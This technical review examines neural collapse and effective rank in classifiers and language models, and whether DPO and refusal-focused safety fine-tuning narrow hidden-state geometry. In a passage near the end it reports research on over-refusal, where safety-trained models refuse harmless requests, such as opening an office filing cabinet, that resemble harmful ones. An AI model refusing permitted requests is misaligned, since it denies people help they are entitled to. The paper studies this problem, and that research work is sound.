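Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class. Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights. To see what the two do together, theorists use the unconstrained features model, which ignores how the network computes its representations and lets each one take any value. A common version minimises

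−(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + (λ/2)(Σ_c ‖w_c‖² + Σᵢ ‖hᵢ‖²),

where yᵢ is the label of example i, N is the number of examples and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose two examples of the class "cat" have representations (1, 1) and (1, −1). Moving both to their average, (1, 0), cannot raise their total cross-entropy, because the loss is convex in h. It also reduces the sum of their squared lengths from 4 to 2. Differences between examples of one class therefore add length without reducing the loss, so the best solution has none. Between classes, the best solution has the largest gaps in score possible for a given total length. If all classes are equally common, this means spreading the class means evenly and pointing each class's weights along its mean.

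A real network's representations cannot take arbitrary values, and critics have called the model too simple. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) answer part of this criticism in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*. They prove that in sufficiently deep ResNets and transformers, trained with a penalty on the weights, every best solution is approximately collapsed, and that the approximation tightens with depth. Language models are transformers, but the result does not settle whether they collapse, because the proof assumes that every class has the same number of examples and that identical inputs always have the same label. It also does not show how long training takes to get near the lowest loss.

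### What a collapsed representation leaves out

A clear photograph of a cat and a blurred one that could be a fox end up at the same point in the last layer if both are labelled "cat". The last layer then no longer distinguishes typical images from ambiguous ones, or one breed of cat from another. If new images collapsed as completely as training images, the network would be equally confident in every answer, so its confidence would be no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

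*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse on the training images of CIFAR-10 did not carry over to its test images, which collapsed less. It also found settings where stronger collapse on the training data went with lower accuracy on test data or new tasks.

Collapse also removes similarities between classes, so that the representation of a cat is as far from that of a dog as from that of a truck. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, observed this in small transformers. In one artificial language, each of 800 inputs described a colour (red or blue) and one of four shapes, and the model had to predict one of eight labels, such as RED_CIRCLE. The labels did not encode that RED_CIRCLE is more like RED_SQUARE than BLUE_STAR. After 30 passes through the data, inputs that shared a colour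 or shape nevertheless had similar representations. By 10,000 passes this structure had weakened, and the largest model had moved towards an arrangement in which representations depend only on the label. Collapse was generally strongest near the output, while earlier layers could still show the shared attributes. A probe that reads only the last layer may therefore miss information that the network still computes.

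The best evidence that compression damages confidence comes from *Calibration Bottleneck* (Wang and Zhang, 2024). Wang and Zhang tested how well a classifier's confidence can be repaired after training by using temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one constant chosen on held-out images. This makes the network more or less confident overall without changing which class scores highest. They then measured the remaining expected calibration error (ECE).

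As weight decay increased, the ECE of the unrepaired networks fell at first, but the error left after repair kept rising. To find where in the network this happened, Wang and Zhang froze trained classifiers at successive depths, fitted a new linear classifier to each layer's output and applied temperature scaling to each new classifier as well. The remaining error fell from the early layers to the middle ones, then rose sharply in the last few, which added little accuracy. In ResNet-18, going from the 15th to the 17th layer raised accuracy by only 0.14 points but increased the remaining error a lot.

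They also trained a decoder to reconstruct the original image from each layer. Its errors rose sharply in the same late layers, and rose more when weight decay was strong, which suggests that these layers had discarded more of the image. To counter this, they froze layers progressively during training, starting from the output end, so that the last layers had less time to compress. Each cell in the table gives the ECE after temperature scaling, then the accuracy, both in per cent, for one of the two networks in their main comparison.

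| Images | Weight decay 0.0001 | Weight decay 0.0005 | Progressive freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.44; 95.5 | 0.77; 95.0 | 0.55; 95.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.83; 94.4 | 1.03; 95.1 | 0.58; 94.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.61; 73.8 | 4.60; 77.3 | 0.93; 75.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.43; 54.1 | 1.66; 53.1 | 0.96; 56.1 |

The CIFAR-100 row shows the trade-off most clearly. Stronger decay raised accuracy by 3.5 points but left 1.8 times as much calibration error. Progressive freezing, with the same strong decay, cut that error by four fifths but lost about half of the accuracy gain. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers intervened on the layers they suspected. But freezing changes more than compression, and remaining ECE does not measure discrimination. Log loss after temperature scaling, which depends on both accuracy and confidence, improved from 0.99 to 0.92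 under stronger decay. The experiment therefore shows that a single rescaling could not repair the compressed networks' confidence, but it does not show that they had lost all useful information about their uncertainty.

Over-compression in later layers may still explain poor calibration in classifiers, and *Calibration in One Go* (2026) mentions it among earlier findings. But Wang and Zhang studied only image classifiers. Preference-tuned language models are often overconfident too, but compression need not be the cause.

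### Why next-token prediction is different

A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each token in its vocabulary. Its last layer compares the hidden state with a weight vector for every token, and pretraining uses cross-entropy, usually with weight decay. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) asked whether such a model undergoes neural collapse, and listed four conditions for it that language modelling does not meet.

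- *Few classes.* A simplex needs at least C−1 dimensions. The children's stories that Wu and Papyan used for training contain 29,233 different tokens, while their models had between 64 and 1,024 dimensions. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens.
- *Equally common classes.* Tokens in the stories occurred about 16,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of over 32,000.
- *One right answer per input.* Over half of the training sequences begin "Once upon a time", but a comma comes next in only three quarters of those.
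- *Training far beyond zero error.* Developers rarely pass over the same text more than a few times.

The third condition matters most here, because without it collapse would make the predictions worse. The best possible model gives a comma a probability of 0.75 after "Once upon a time", but in other contexts that probability may be 0.99. If every context that precedes a comma had the same hidden state, the model would have to give the comma the same probability each time, and its loss would rise. The averaging argument for the two cats also fails, because contexts with the same next token often differ in which other tokens could have followed.

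When a language model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions, the closest its token means can get to a simplex is an even spread over a sphere, which uses every available dimension. The model could then lose all variation around its token means and still have a high effective rank. Neural collapse comes with dimensional collapse in a classifier with ten classes, but it can occur without it in a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

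Zhao and colleagues point out that ambiguity gives less protection against collapse than it first seems to. Long contexts almost never occur twice, so nearly every context in the training text has exactly one continuation. A model with enough capacity and training time could memorise them all, and theory would then predict collapse. Models trained on their artificial languages, which had one label per input, did collapse. Real language models stop training long before that point, and they do better on new text if they treat similar contexts alike, even when the training text continued them differently.

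Wu and Papyan trained small models, with 3.4 to 205 million parameters, and found partial movement towards collapse. In wider models and after more training, hidden states with the same next token clustered more tightly relative to the distances between the mean hidden states for different tokens. These means also spread more evenly, and the token with the nearest mean was more often the one the model predicted. All three trends were associated with lower loss on new text, but the token weights never aligned with the token means. Across 21 models that differed only in their random seed, tighter clustering was also somewhat associated with lower loss, but it explained only 19 per cent of the variation. Wu and Papyan did not study post-training.

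### Where the variance in a language model goes

Abrahao (2026) argues in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that most of the remaining variation will persist because the model uses it to store context. Many readers took it for unfinished collapse that more training or larger models would remove. The study covers 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Abrahao ran Wikipedia text through each model, recorded the hidden states one layer before the last and grouped them by the token that actually came next. A clustering algorithm then sorted the tokens into ten categories by their mean hidden states.

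The total variance splits exactly into three parts. The first is the variation among contexts that have the same next token, the second is the variation among token means within a category, and the third is the variation among category means. In complete neural collapse the first part would be zero. Four of the models show the range:

| Model | Context, same next token (%) | Tokens within a category (%) | Categories (%) |
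|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7 | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8 | 3.6 | 27.6 |

Context accounted for 79 to 91 per cent of the variance in every model except GPT-2 XL, which Abrahao treats as a degenerate case because its category means lie almost along one line. This share showed no consistent trend with model size and stayed in the same range when Abrahao raised the number of tokens from about 500 to about 25,000.

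This conflicts with the idea that language models approach collapse as they grow, and part of the disagreement comes from the measurements. An earlier version of Abrahao's work reported that variance within categories fell 145-fold from the smallest to the largest Pythia model. The measure divided variance by the fourth power of the distance between means, so it fell whenever vectors became longer. With a measure unaffected by vector length, the trend was flat or slightly reversed. Wu and Papyan's measure has the same fourth power, and their wider models had longer token means, so some of the bunching they found may also be an artefact. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), published three months after Abrahao's paper, still describes language models as approaching neural collapse as they grow.

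Abrahao found a second pitfall in the average cosine between class means, which earlier work had treated as evidence for a simplex. If C vectors have equal length and sum to zero, their average pairwise cosine is −1/(C−1) however they are arranged. For example, the vectors from the centre of a square to its corners have an average cosine of −1/3, as do those of a regular tetrahedron. Only the spread of the individual cosines distinguishes the two.

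A large share of variance does not by itself show that a model is storing anything useful. In OLMo-2, another pretrained model, context accounted for 98.8 per cent of the variance before any training. This share fell to 72.5 per cent during training and later rose to about 80 per cent. The stronger part of Abrahao's argument is therefore a theorem relating variance to predictions.

Take a category with two tokens, "he" and "she", and consider only contexts where one of them comes next. Let q be the probability of "she" given that the next token is one of the two, and q̄ the average of q over these contexts. The information that context carries about the choice is I, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from q̄. It is zero if the model makes the same prediction in every context. Let u be the difference between the two tokens' weight vectors, R an upper limit on its length, and D the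 total variance of the hidden states across all these contexts, whichever of the two tokens comes next. Then

D ≥ 16 q̄(1−q̄) I / R².

The proof has three steps.

1. The divergence of q from q̄ is at most (q − q̄)²/(q̄(1−q̄)). Averaging over contexts gives Var(q) ≥ q̄(1−q̄) I, so predictions that carry information must vary.
2. The model computes q by applying the logistic function to u·h plus a constant. The slope of that function never exceeds 1/4, so Var(q) ≤ Var(u·h)/16.
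3. The variance of u·h is at most R²D. Putting the three inequalities together gives the floor.

If a model gives "she" a probability of 0.9 in half of the contexts and 0.1 in the other half, q̄ is 0.5 and I is 0.37, so D must be at least 1.47/R². If all the hidden states were at one point, D would be zero and the model would give "she" the same probability in every context. So the hidden states for a pair of tokens cannot all shrink to a single point if the model uses context to choose between them.

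The floor is less protective than the paper's title suggests. It is compatible with neural collapse itself, in which the contexts for "he" would gather at one point and those for "she" at another, because the distance between the two points counts towards D. A severe dimensional collapse would also satisfy it, because the floor applies to variance rather than the number of dimensions, and all the required variance can lie along the single direction u. The floor depends on the information that the model uses in its own predictions, so it would drop if fine-tuning made those predictions less sensitive to context. Longer weight vectors also allow a tighter cloud.

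Abrahao checked the inequality on 286 pairs of tokens in four models. It held for every pair, as the theorem guarantees, but the median variance along u was 21 times the required minimum. More informatively, this variance rose and fell with the information I across pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.94. For whole categories of tokens, the spread of the token means also tracked the information in all 16 combinations of model and grouping method, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.85 wherever there were more than ten categories. Variation among contexts with the same next token, by far the largest part of the total, showed no such relation. Abrahao suggests that this variation stores context for the rest of the model's predictions, but the experiments do not establish that.

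The floor is still a conjecture for categories of more than two tokens. Abrahao expects any general version to be weak, by a factor of 10,000 or more for a category of about 500 tokens. The required variance appears as a spread between token means, but this is an empirical finding and doesn't follow from the theorem.

These shares also changed differently during pretraining than they did in the artificial languages of Zhao and colleagues. In Pythia, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15 to 21 per cent within the first thousand steps, fell to 5 to 7 per cent by mid-training, then grew again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six model sizes. In Pythia-1B it never recovered, for unknown reasons. OLMo-2 followed a similar course to Pythia and met three of the four criteria that Abrahao had fixed in advance. Abrahao measured only pretrained models, not instruction-tuned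 ones.

### Fine-tuning a language model as a classifier

Fine-tuning a model to choose between a few labels can remove two of the obstacles to collapse, the huge vocabulary and the ambiguous contexts. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, fine-tuned BERT-Base, an early transformer language model, on two such tasks. One was to label online comments as toxic or not, and the other was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They also fine-tuned an image network, ResNet-50, on photographs of birds and of celebrities.

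The researchers did not find the collapse they expected. Retraining only the last layer on held-out data often improves accuracy for groups that are rare in the training data, and they had suspected that this works by undoing the effects of collapse. In all four tasks, the ratio of variance within classes to variance between them fell during the first few passes through the data and then stayed roughly constant. It was still not approaching zero after more than three times the usual number of training steps. The ratio on training data also stayed within a factor of ten of the ratio on held-out data, whereas collapse should make the training ratio far smaller.

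The result is weaker because the study seems to have measured BERT's hidden states for the whole text, although a BERT classifier normally reads only the vector at the first position. The measured vectors had 98,304 or 168,960 entries, which is 768 (the width of BERT-Base) for each of 128 or 220 tokens. The vector at that first position could have collapsed while the others kept their variation.

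## Do preference and safety training share the causes of collapse?

Developers fine-tune chat models on preferences between replies and on examples of refusals, and seldom on choosing between fixed labels, the task used in the BERT experiments. Direct preference optimization (DPO) looks like contrastive learning, because its loss has the same form as InfoNCE, a contrastive loss. Refusal training looks more like classification, because the model learns to give almost the same reply to many different prompts.

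### DPO as a contrastive loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a prompt x, a reply y⁺ that people preferred and a reply y⁻ that they rejected. Let π(y | x) be the model's probability of giving reply y, and π_ref(y | x) the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before this training. Each reply has the score

r(y) = β ln [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ],

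which is positive if training has made the reply more likely. The constant β sets how much a change in probability counts. With σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)), the loss is

−ln σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ) = −ln [ exp r(y⁺) / ( exp r(y⁺) + exp r(y⁻) ) ].

Li and colleagues point out that the right-hand side is InfoNCE with one negative example. The prompt corresponds to the first view of an image, the preferred reply to the second view of the same image, and the rejected reply to the other image. Before training, both scores are zero, so the fraction is 1/2 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 0.1 the scores differ by 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63.

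This identity is not in dispute. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) had already derived DPO as a limiting case of an InfoNCE loss with two replies, and *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) derives DPO from a related method with one noise sample. But we can infer little from the word "contrastive" alone. *ReNCE* (2026) objects that one published framework is loose enough to include any method that pushes good and bad outcomes in opposite directions.

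We also can't tell from the form DPO shares with SimCLR whether DPO should add dimensions or remove them. Li and colleagues use this shared form to explain why effective rank might rise, since SimCLR's representations grow more complex as the network learns to separate its examples. Jing and colleagues found that SimCLR's embeddings end up with fewer dimensions than are available. Both can be true of SimCLR, so we have to predict DPO's effect from how its own loss moves hidden states.

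### Where the likeness fails

SimCLR spreads embeddings out by pushing different images apart. DPO has no such repulsion, because it compares two replies to one prompt and never compares two prompts. *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (2024), which applies DPO to models that answer questions about images, identifies the choice of negatives as the main difference between the two methods. It uses the reply to an altered copy of an image as the rejected reply, while SimCLR would pair the altered copy with the original. DPO also lacks the pull between views that lets strong alterations destroy a feature, so the first of Jing's two causes has no direct counterpart in DPO.

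The second cause, in which small directions grow too slowly, matters less because DPO starts from a pretrained model whose directions have already grown. Uneven growth could still shape the update when developers freeze the model and train only a low-rank adapter, as many do. An adapter is a product of two thin matrices that is added to a weight matrix. This product has the two-layer structure that Jing and colleagues analysed, so the update may concentrate in a few directions, but the model keeps its pretrained weights.

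DPO also has an anchor. It scores each reply relative to the reference model, and its gradient carries the weight σ(r(y⁻) − r(y⁺)), where r is the score, y⁺ the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected one. The weight starts at 1/2 for every pair, however probable the preferred reply was under the original model, and shrinks as the preferred reply's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weight could cause the model to degenerate. DPO rewards a change from the starting model, and this affects the spread of the model's hidden states.

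Finally, DPO scores outputs, while SimCLR scores the angles between embeddings. A language model can change its outputs without changing its hidden states. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) shows that if the output layer is also trainable and replies are one token long, the weight vectors for the preferred and rejected tokens receive exactly opposite updates. The model can then learn part of the preference by changing those two vectors.

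### A worked case with one-token replies

The following derivation is an illustration, not a published theorem. It uses the unconstrained features model, in which each prompt's hidden state h can take any value. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) also applies this model to DPO. The derivation assumes that every reply is one token and that the output layer, which has a weight vector w for each token, stays frozen.

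1. The log-probability of a token is w·h minus a constant that is the same for every token. Subtracting the two replies removes the constant and leaves v·h, where v = w₊ − w₋ is the difference between the two reply vectors.
2. The reference model does the same with the original state h₀. The difference in scores is therefore m = β v·(h − h₀), and the loss is −ln σ(m).
3. The gradient of the loss with respect to h is −βσ(−m)v. Gradient descent moves the hidden state along v, with strength βσ(−m).

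Now suppose every pair has the same stylistic contrast, such as "Certainly" over "Yeah". All prompts then share one v. They all start at m = 0, so they receive the same push at every step as m grows. Every state moves from h₀ to h₀ + sv, with the same s. The mean of the states shifts, but their centred covariance and effective rank stay the same.

Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred token behaves differently because its loss has no reference term. If the two tokens are the only options, the loss is −ln σ(v·h) and the push has strength σ(−v·h). Training therefore pushes a prompt's state harder when it leans towards "Yeah" than when it already leans towards "Certainly". The table gives values of v·h, the lean towards the preferred token, for two prompts taken through the same amount of training, with β and the length of v both set to one.

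| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| After DPO | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1.16 | 1.91 | 0.75 |

Supervised fine-tuning has cut the variance along v to about a seventh and left the variance in every perpendicular direction unchanged. This can raise or lower effective rank, depending on the initial variances. In a four-dimensional cloud with equal variances, effective rank would fall from 4 to 3.4. If v had started with ten times the variance of each of the other three directions, effective rank would rise from 2.2 to almost 4.

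In a real model, prompts share weights, so some states move further than others even under DPO. DPO pushes harder on the states that have moved less, because their m is lower. This evens out the distances they move, but not their final positions. For DPO to narrow the cloud, the states that began furthest from the preference would also have to move furthest, and the loss doesn't ensure that.

### Does DPO really move everything the same way?

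Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that DPO shifts a model's hidden states in nearly the same direction for every prompt. They trained Llama-2-7B with DPO and compared each prompt's final hidden state before and after training. The cosine similarity between a prompt's shift and the average shift was mostly between 0.92 and 0.96. When they stacked the shifts into a matrix, its second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first. They also report a sharp fall in spectral entropy in the upper layers, which they interpret as lost diversity.

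Nearly parallel shifts are consistent with the worked case, but they are not evidence of collapse. If every state moves by the same vector, the matrix of shifts has rank one, but the states still vary in as many dimensions as before. A shared shift alone can also lower spectral entropy if the calculation doesn't subtract the mean. The preprint's bibliography is unreliable too, so its numbers need replication.

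*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) explains that the argument for a single direction is limited because each pair of tokens has its own v, so a varied dataset need not have a common direction. For longer replies, the relation in step 1 holds exactly only where the two replies first diverge, because after that the model computes separate hidden states for each reply. One weight still multiplies the gradient of every token in a pair of replies, as *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows, but the gradients can point in many directions.

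According to *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024), the gradient for longer replies resembles the one-token case but has extra interaction terms, which depend on how closely the embeddings of different tokens align. These terms are one way that training on some prompts could affect others.

A push along v can do damage without removing any dimensions. Razin and colleagues show that it also favours every other token whose weight vector aligns with v. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. Similarly, when they used DPO to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe prompts, its refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Both replies were refusals in over 70 per cent of the training pairs, and training only on the 5 per cent of pairs with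 the most distinct replies prevented the drop. The direction of the push is enough to explain these changes, though they could be mistaken for collapse if only the behaviour were observed.

### When many prompts share one refusal

Safety training often teaches a model to answer very different requests with the same few phrases. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) simulated this in an artificial language by giving every unsafe input the same one-token reply.

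In supervised refusal training, the refused prompts are much like one class in a classifier. A request for a weapon and a request for a forged passport differ in nearly everything but have the same target, and the loss compares each prediction with the refusal template, just as a classifier's loss compares each prediction with a label. Contrastive learning with strong alterations also trains a model to treat very different inputs alike, but it compares their hidden states, which supervised refusal training never does. If every training prompt were refused, the model could ignore the prompt and refuse everything, so Jain and colleagues also trained on safe inputs with ordinary replies.

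The table above shows that this could shrink the spread of the refused prompts along the direction that separates refusing from complying. Differences in topic lie partly in other directions, where the worked case leaves the spread unchanged. Full neural collapse would remove those differences too, but it needs a further pressure, such as a penalty on the length of the hidden states. Weight decay can supply that pressure, but it has little time to do so because fine-tuning is usually brief.

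Abrahao's information floor would not prevent such a collapse on refused prompts. Suppose refusals begin with "I" and compliant replies begin with "Sure". If the model gives "I" a probability of 0.99 on every refused prompt, the prompt carries no information about the first word, so the floor on the spread of hidden states is zero. Adding harmless prompts, which get "Sure", raises the floor, but the hidden states could still meet it by forming two tight clusters, one for refused prompts and one for harmless ones.

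Most other choices still depend on context. After a harmless question about France, the model has to choose between "Paris" and "Lyon", and the floor for that pair does not change unless training changes the predictions. Even in a refusal, later words may depend on the topic, as in "I can't help you forge a passport". The first hidden state of the reply could lose the topic, but the model would still have to get it from somewhere else, such as the prompt tokens.

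Jain and colleagues found that safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters after safety training, in their small models and in the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. Safety training also made the model less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs. They traced the effect to small weight changes that steer unsafe inputs into directions that a later weight matrix maps to zero. This doesn't show that the model lost information, though it looks like local narrowing. A transformer layer adds its output to the vector it received, so information that one layer's weights map to zero can still reach the next layer. Separate clusters also add variance along the line between them, which can lower effective rank even if variance in other directions stays the same. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) notes from earlier work that a model can encode harmfulness separately from refusal, so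 refusing different requests in the same way need not erase what made each one harmful.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that refusal in safety-trained models spreads to harmless requests whose hidden states resemble those of refused ones. One such request asked how to open an office filing cabinet "legally and securely". Refusals became rarer as the researchers reworded such requests to be less like the harmful training prompts. Any narrowing would probably also spread to neighbouring prompts first.

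### What this predicts

DPO on a common stylistic contrast should mostly shift the mean hidden state. Supervised refusal training should reduce the spread of hidden states along the direction that separates refusing from complying, mainly on refused prompts and similar ones, and mainly where the model begins its reply. A newly trained probe should still find the topic of a refused request, at least at the prompt's own tokens.

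One experiment suggests that effects can be this local. *The Value Axis* (2026) used DPO to teach 50 models to pick a particular word, which raised their average accuracy from 0.27 to 0.88. In ten of these models, the researchers examined a direction in the hidden states that reflects whether the model is on the right track. After training, the preferred word ranked higher along this direction when it appeared in the model's reply, but not when it appeared in the user's prompt. Other directions at the prompt tokens may still have changed.

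These mechanisms would not necessarily cause global collapse. A single contrast affects one direction out of several thousand, and the model must still tell contexts apart in ordinary text. A wider loss is possible, because shared weights could spread the effect and a large dataset contains many contrasts. But neither the form of the DPO loss nor the sameness of refusals would be enough to explain a sharp fall in effective rank on ordinary text, with variance shrinking along many directions.

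## Does the number of dimensions in use fall during post-training?

Two teams have tracked effective rank through successive stages of post-training. During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage both examined, Li and colleagues found that effective rank rose, while Liu and colleagues found that it fell. Other researchers have measured weights, features or average shifts. Their results are less direct evidence but help explain the disagreement.

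### Three stages of Tülu 3.1

Li and colleagues studied Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1. It went through SFT on a broad mix of instructions and conversations, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). At checkpoints during this training, the researchers ran many texts through the model and kept the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each text. The model uses this vector to predict the next word, and it can contain information from the whole text.

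Effective rank rose steadily through SFT and DPO, the two stages that usually shape behaviour, then fell steadily through RLVR, which rewards correct answers. The paper plots these changes without stating their size. If the pattern holds generally, it contradicts the first step of the hypothesis, that fine-tuning for behaviour reduces the number of dimensions in use.

Li and colleagues suggest that the rise occurs because a model expands its representations during SFT to memorise particular instructions, and that the model becomes less robust to others. To test this, they fine-tuned versions of OLMo-2-1B from different points in its pretraining on one set of conversations. Versions with more pretraining had higher effective rank and lower loss on conversations of that kind, but their loss on a different set levelled off or got slightly worse. Their win rate against versions fine-tuned on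 the other set fell from 14 to 9 per cent. However, this experiment varied the amount of pretraining, so it does not show that a rise in rank during SFT makes a model less robust.

The fall during RLVR came with a change in how the model solved competition mathematics. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, it solved more problems than the DPO checkpoint when both had 16 attempts at each (pass@16), but fewer when both had 256 (pass@256). This can happen when a model becomes more reliable but explores less. For example, a model with a 2 per cent chance of success on every attempt at every problem will solve about 28 per cent of the problems within 16 attempts and 99 per cent within 256. If training then makes it solve half of the problems every time and the other half never, both scores become 50 per cent.

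That is a form of output collapse, and it accompanied the fall in rank. Either could have happened without the other, though, and Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational. They also followed only one model, with one order of training stages. RLVR came last, so the fall in rank may depend on the SFT and DPO before it. They checked that their results did not depend on the layer, the texts or the number of texts, but they did so for pretraining, not post-training.

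A rise in effective rank can be misleading, just as a fall can. If the eigenvalues 10, 1, 1, 1 become 5, 1, 1, 1, effective rank rises from 2.2 to 2.9, although no direction has gained any variance. Only the raw eigenvalues would show whether something like this happened in Tülu.

### Four stages of SFT on Qwen2.5-1.5B

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on general instructions, mathematics, code and refusals, in that order, using low-rank adapters by default. After each stage, they ran the same 12,000 texts through the model, each with a prompt and a fixed reply, and pooled hidden states from many tokens. They divided effective rank by the number of available dimensions, so a value of 1 would mean the hidden states spread equally in all directions. Multiplying this value by the model's 1,536 dimensions gives the approximate counts in the third column.

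| After | Effective rank (share) | Dimensions | Logit entropy | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.74 | 1,140 | 4.34 | 54.2 |
| General instructions | 0.71 | 1,090 | 4.12 | 62.8 |
| Mathematics | 0.66 | 1,010 | 3.88 | 67.5 |
| Code | 0.63 | 970 | 3.74 | 66.9 |
| Safety | 0.58 | 890 | 3.21 | 70.1 |

Logit entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. If the values are in nats, 4.34 is equivalent to an even choice among 77 tokens and 3.21 to an even choice among 25. Both seem high for texts that include a lot of mathematics and code, where the next token is often nearly certain.

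These results support a fall in dimensionality, but they don't show that it is specific to behaviour-targeted training. Training on general instructions and safety lowered the share by a combined 0.08, as did training on mathematics and code. Mathematics alone lowered it by 0.05, the same as safety. Safety training has a much more distinctive effect on the outputs, where it accounts for almost half of the total fall in entropy.

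Another problem is that safety came last, so its effect might depend on the three stages before it. To address this, Liu and colleagues included a sequence that starts with safety and another that swaps mathematics and code. But they compare the orders only in a chart, and do not state in the text what happened to effective rank when safety came first. A short refresh on general instructions after the safety stage raised the share from 0.58 to 0.64, whereas general instructions had lowered it at the start, which suggests that order matters.

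Another table in the paper gives better evidence that safety training is unusual. It lists a "collapse index" for four models from three families, and safety training has the highest (worst) score in all four, above training on long chains of reasoning, mathematics and code. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the index is 0.41 for safety and 0.31 for mathematics. But the index averages five measures, including the similarity of hidden states and the overlap between adapter updates, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean a large loss of rank.

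### How far to trust the fall

The paper's reporting is thin for such a strong conclusion. Its results tables give no confidence intervals, although the text mentions three seeds for the core runs. The table of effective ranks does not specify a layer, though the paper argues that collapse is concentrated in the middle and late layers. Calibration is a central part of the paper's hypothesis but appears only in a chart. Two tables on robustness checks and statistics have columns headed "Expected interpretation" and "Evidence needed", and list what each check should establish but not its result.

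The text also says that the target score "improves monotonically", but in the table it drops from 67.5 to 66.9 after the code stage. The drop may mean little, because the paper describes this score as performance on whatever the model has just learned, so successive rows may refer to different tasks.

A more serious gap is the missing control. Liu and colleagues say that collapse grows with the amount of training, but their tables don't include the comparison they call for with an equal amount of general instruction tuning.

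Even if every number is right, the fall could be due to added variance. Suppose safety training creates one new direction that separates requests to refuse from requests to answer, and leaves the relative sizes of all the others unchanged. If the new direction holds a share s of the total variance, the effective rank R becomes

R′ = exp( −s ln s − (1−s) ln(1−s) + (1−s) ln R ).

With R = 970, a single direction with just over 3 per cent of the variance is enough to lower the effective rank to 890, which is the whole fall during the safety stage. A single direction with 7 per cent would account for the fall over all four stages. The original directions would not have lost any variance in either case.

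The participation ratio could have helped rule this out. If one direction holds 7 per cent of the variance, the ratio can't exceed about 200, whereas it would hardly change if many weak directions faded. Liu and colleagues define this measure but don't tabulate it.

### Is 0.74 a plausible starting point?

A share of 0.74 requires a very even spectrum. Even if the rest of the variance is spread evenly over the other 1,535 dimensions, the largest direction can hold at most 8 per cent of the variance. Li and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of language models follow a power law, in which the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i^α. With 1,536 dimensions, a share of 0.74 requires an α just over 0.5, while an α of 1 gives a share of 0.15.

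The middle layers are especially unlikely to be so even. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the opening token can dominate them. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme peak activation of 7,968 in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. If the hidden states contain such an outlier and the pooled tokens include it, one direction will probably exceed the 8 per cent limit. The same study found that instruction tuning mainly changed peak activations in late layers and left the pattern in the middle layers unchanged.

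These comparisons are indirect, so 0.74 may still be correct. The last layer may have a much more even spectrum than the middle ones, or the researchers may have left out the outliers. The figure is also compatible with the much lower numbers in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025), which found intrinsic dimensions of about 5 to 38 in models with 768 to 4,096 dimensions. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways a point can move within the cloud, so a curved line has an intrinsic dimension of one even if it winds through a hundred dimensions.

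### Why stable weights don't settle the question

Weights are easier to compare than hidden states because they don't depend on the choice of text. In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) compared models before and after 29 steps of post-training. The models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the training methods included SFT, DPO, RLVR and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that InstructGPT's developers used for RLHF.

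The researchers listed the singular values (stretch factors) of each weight matrix from largest to smallest and computed the cosine similarity between the lists before and after training. The similarity, averaged over a model's matrices, was at least 0.9999 in every case, even where SFT had changed the weights by 29 per cent of their original size. The DPO and PPO stages that followed SFT changed the weights by less than 1 per cent.

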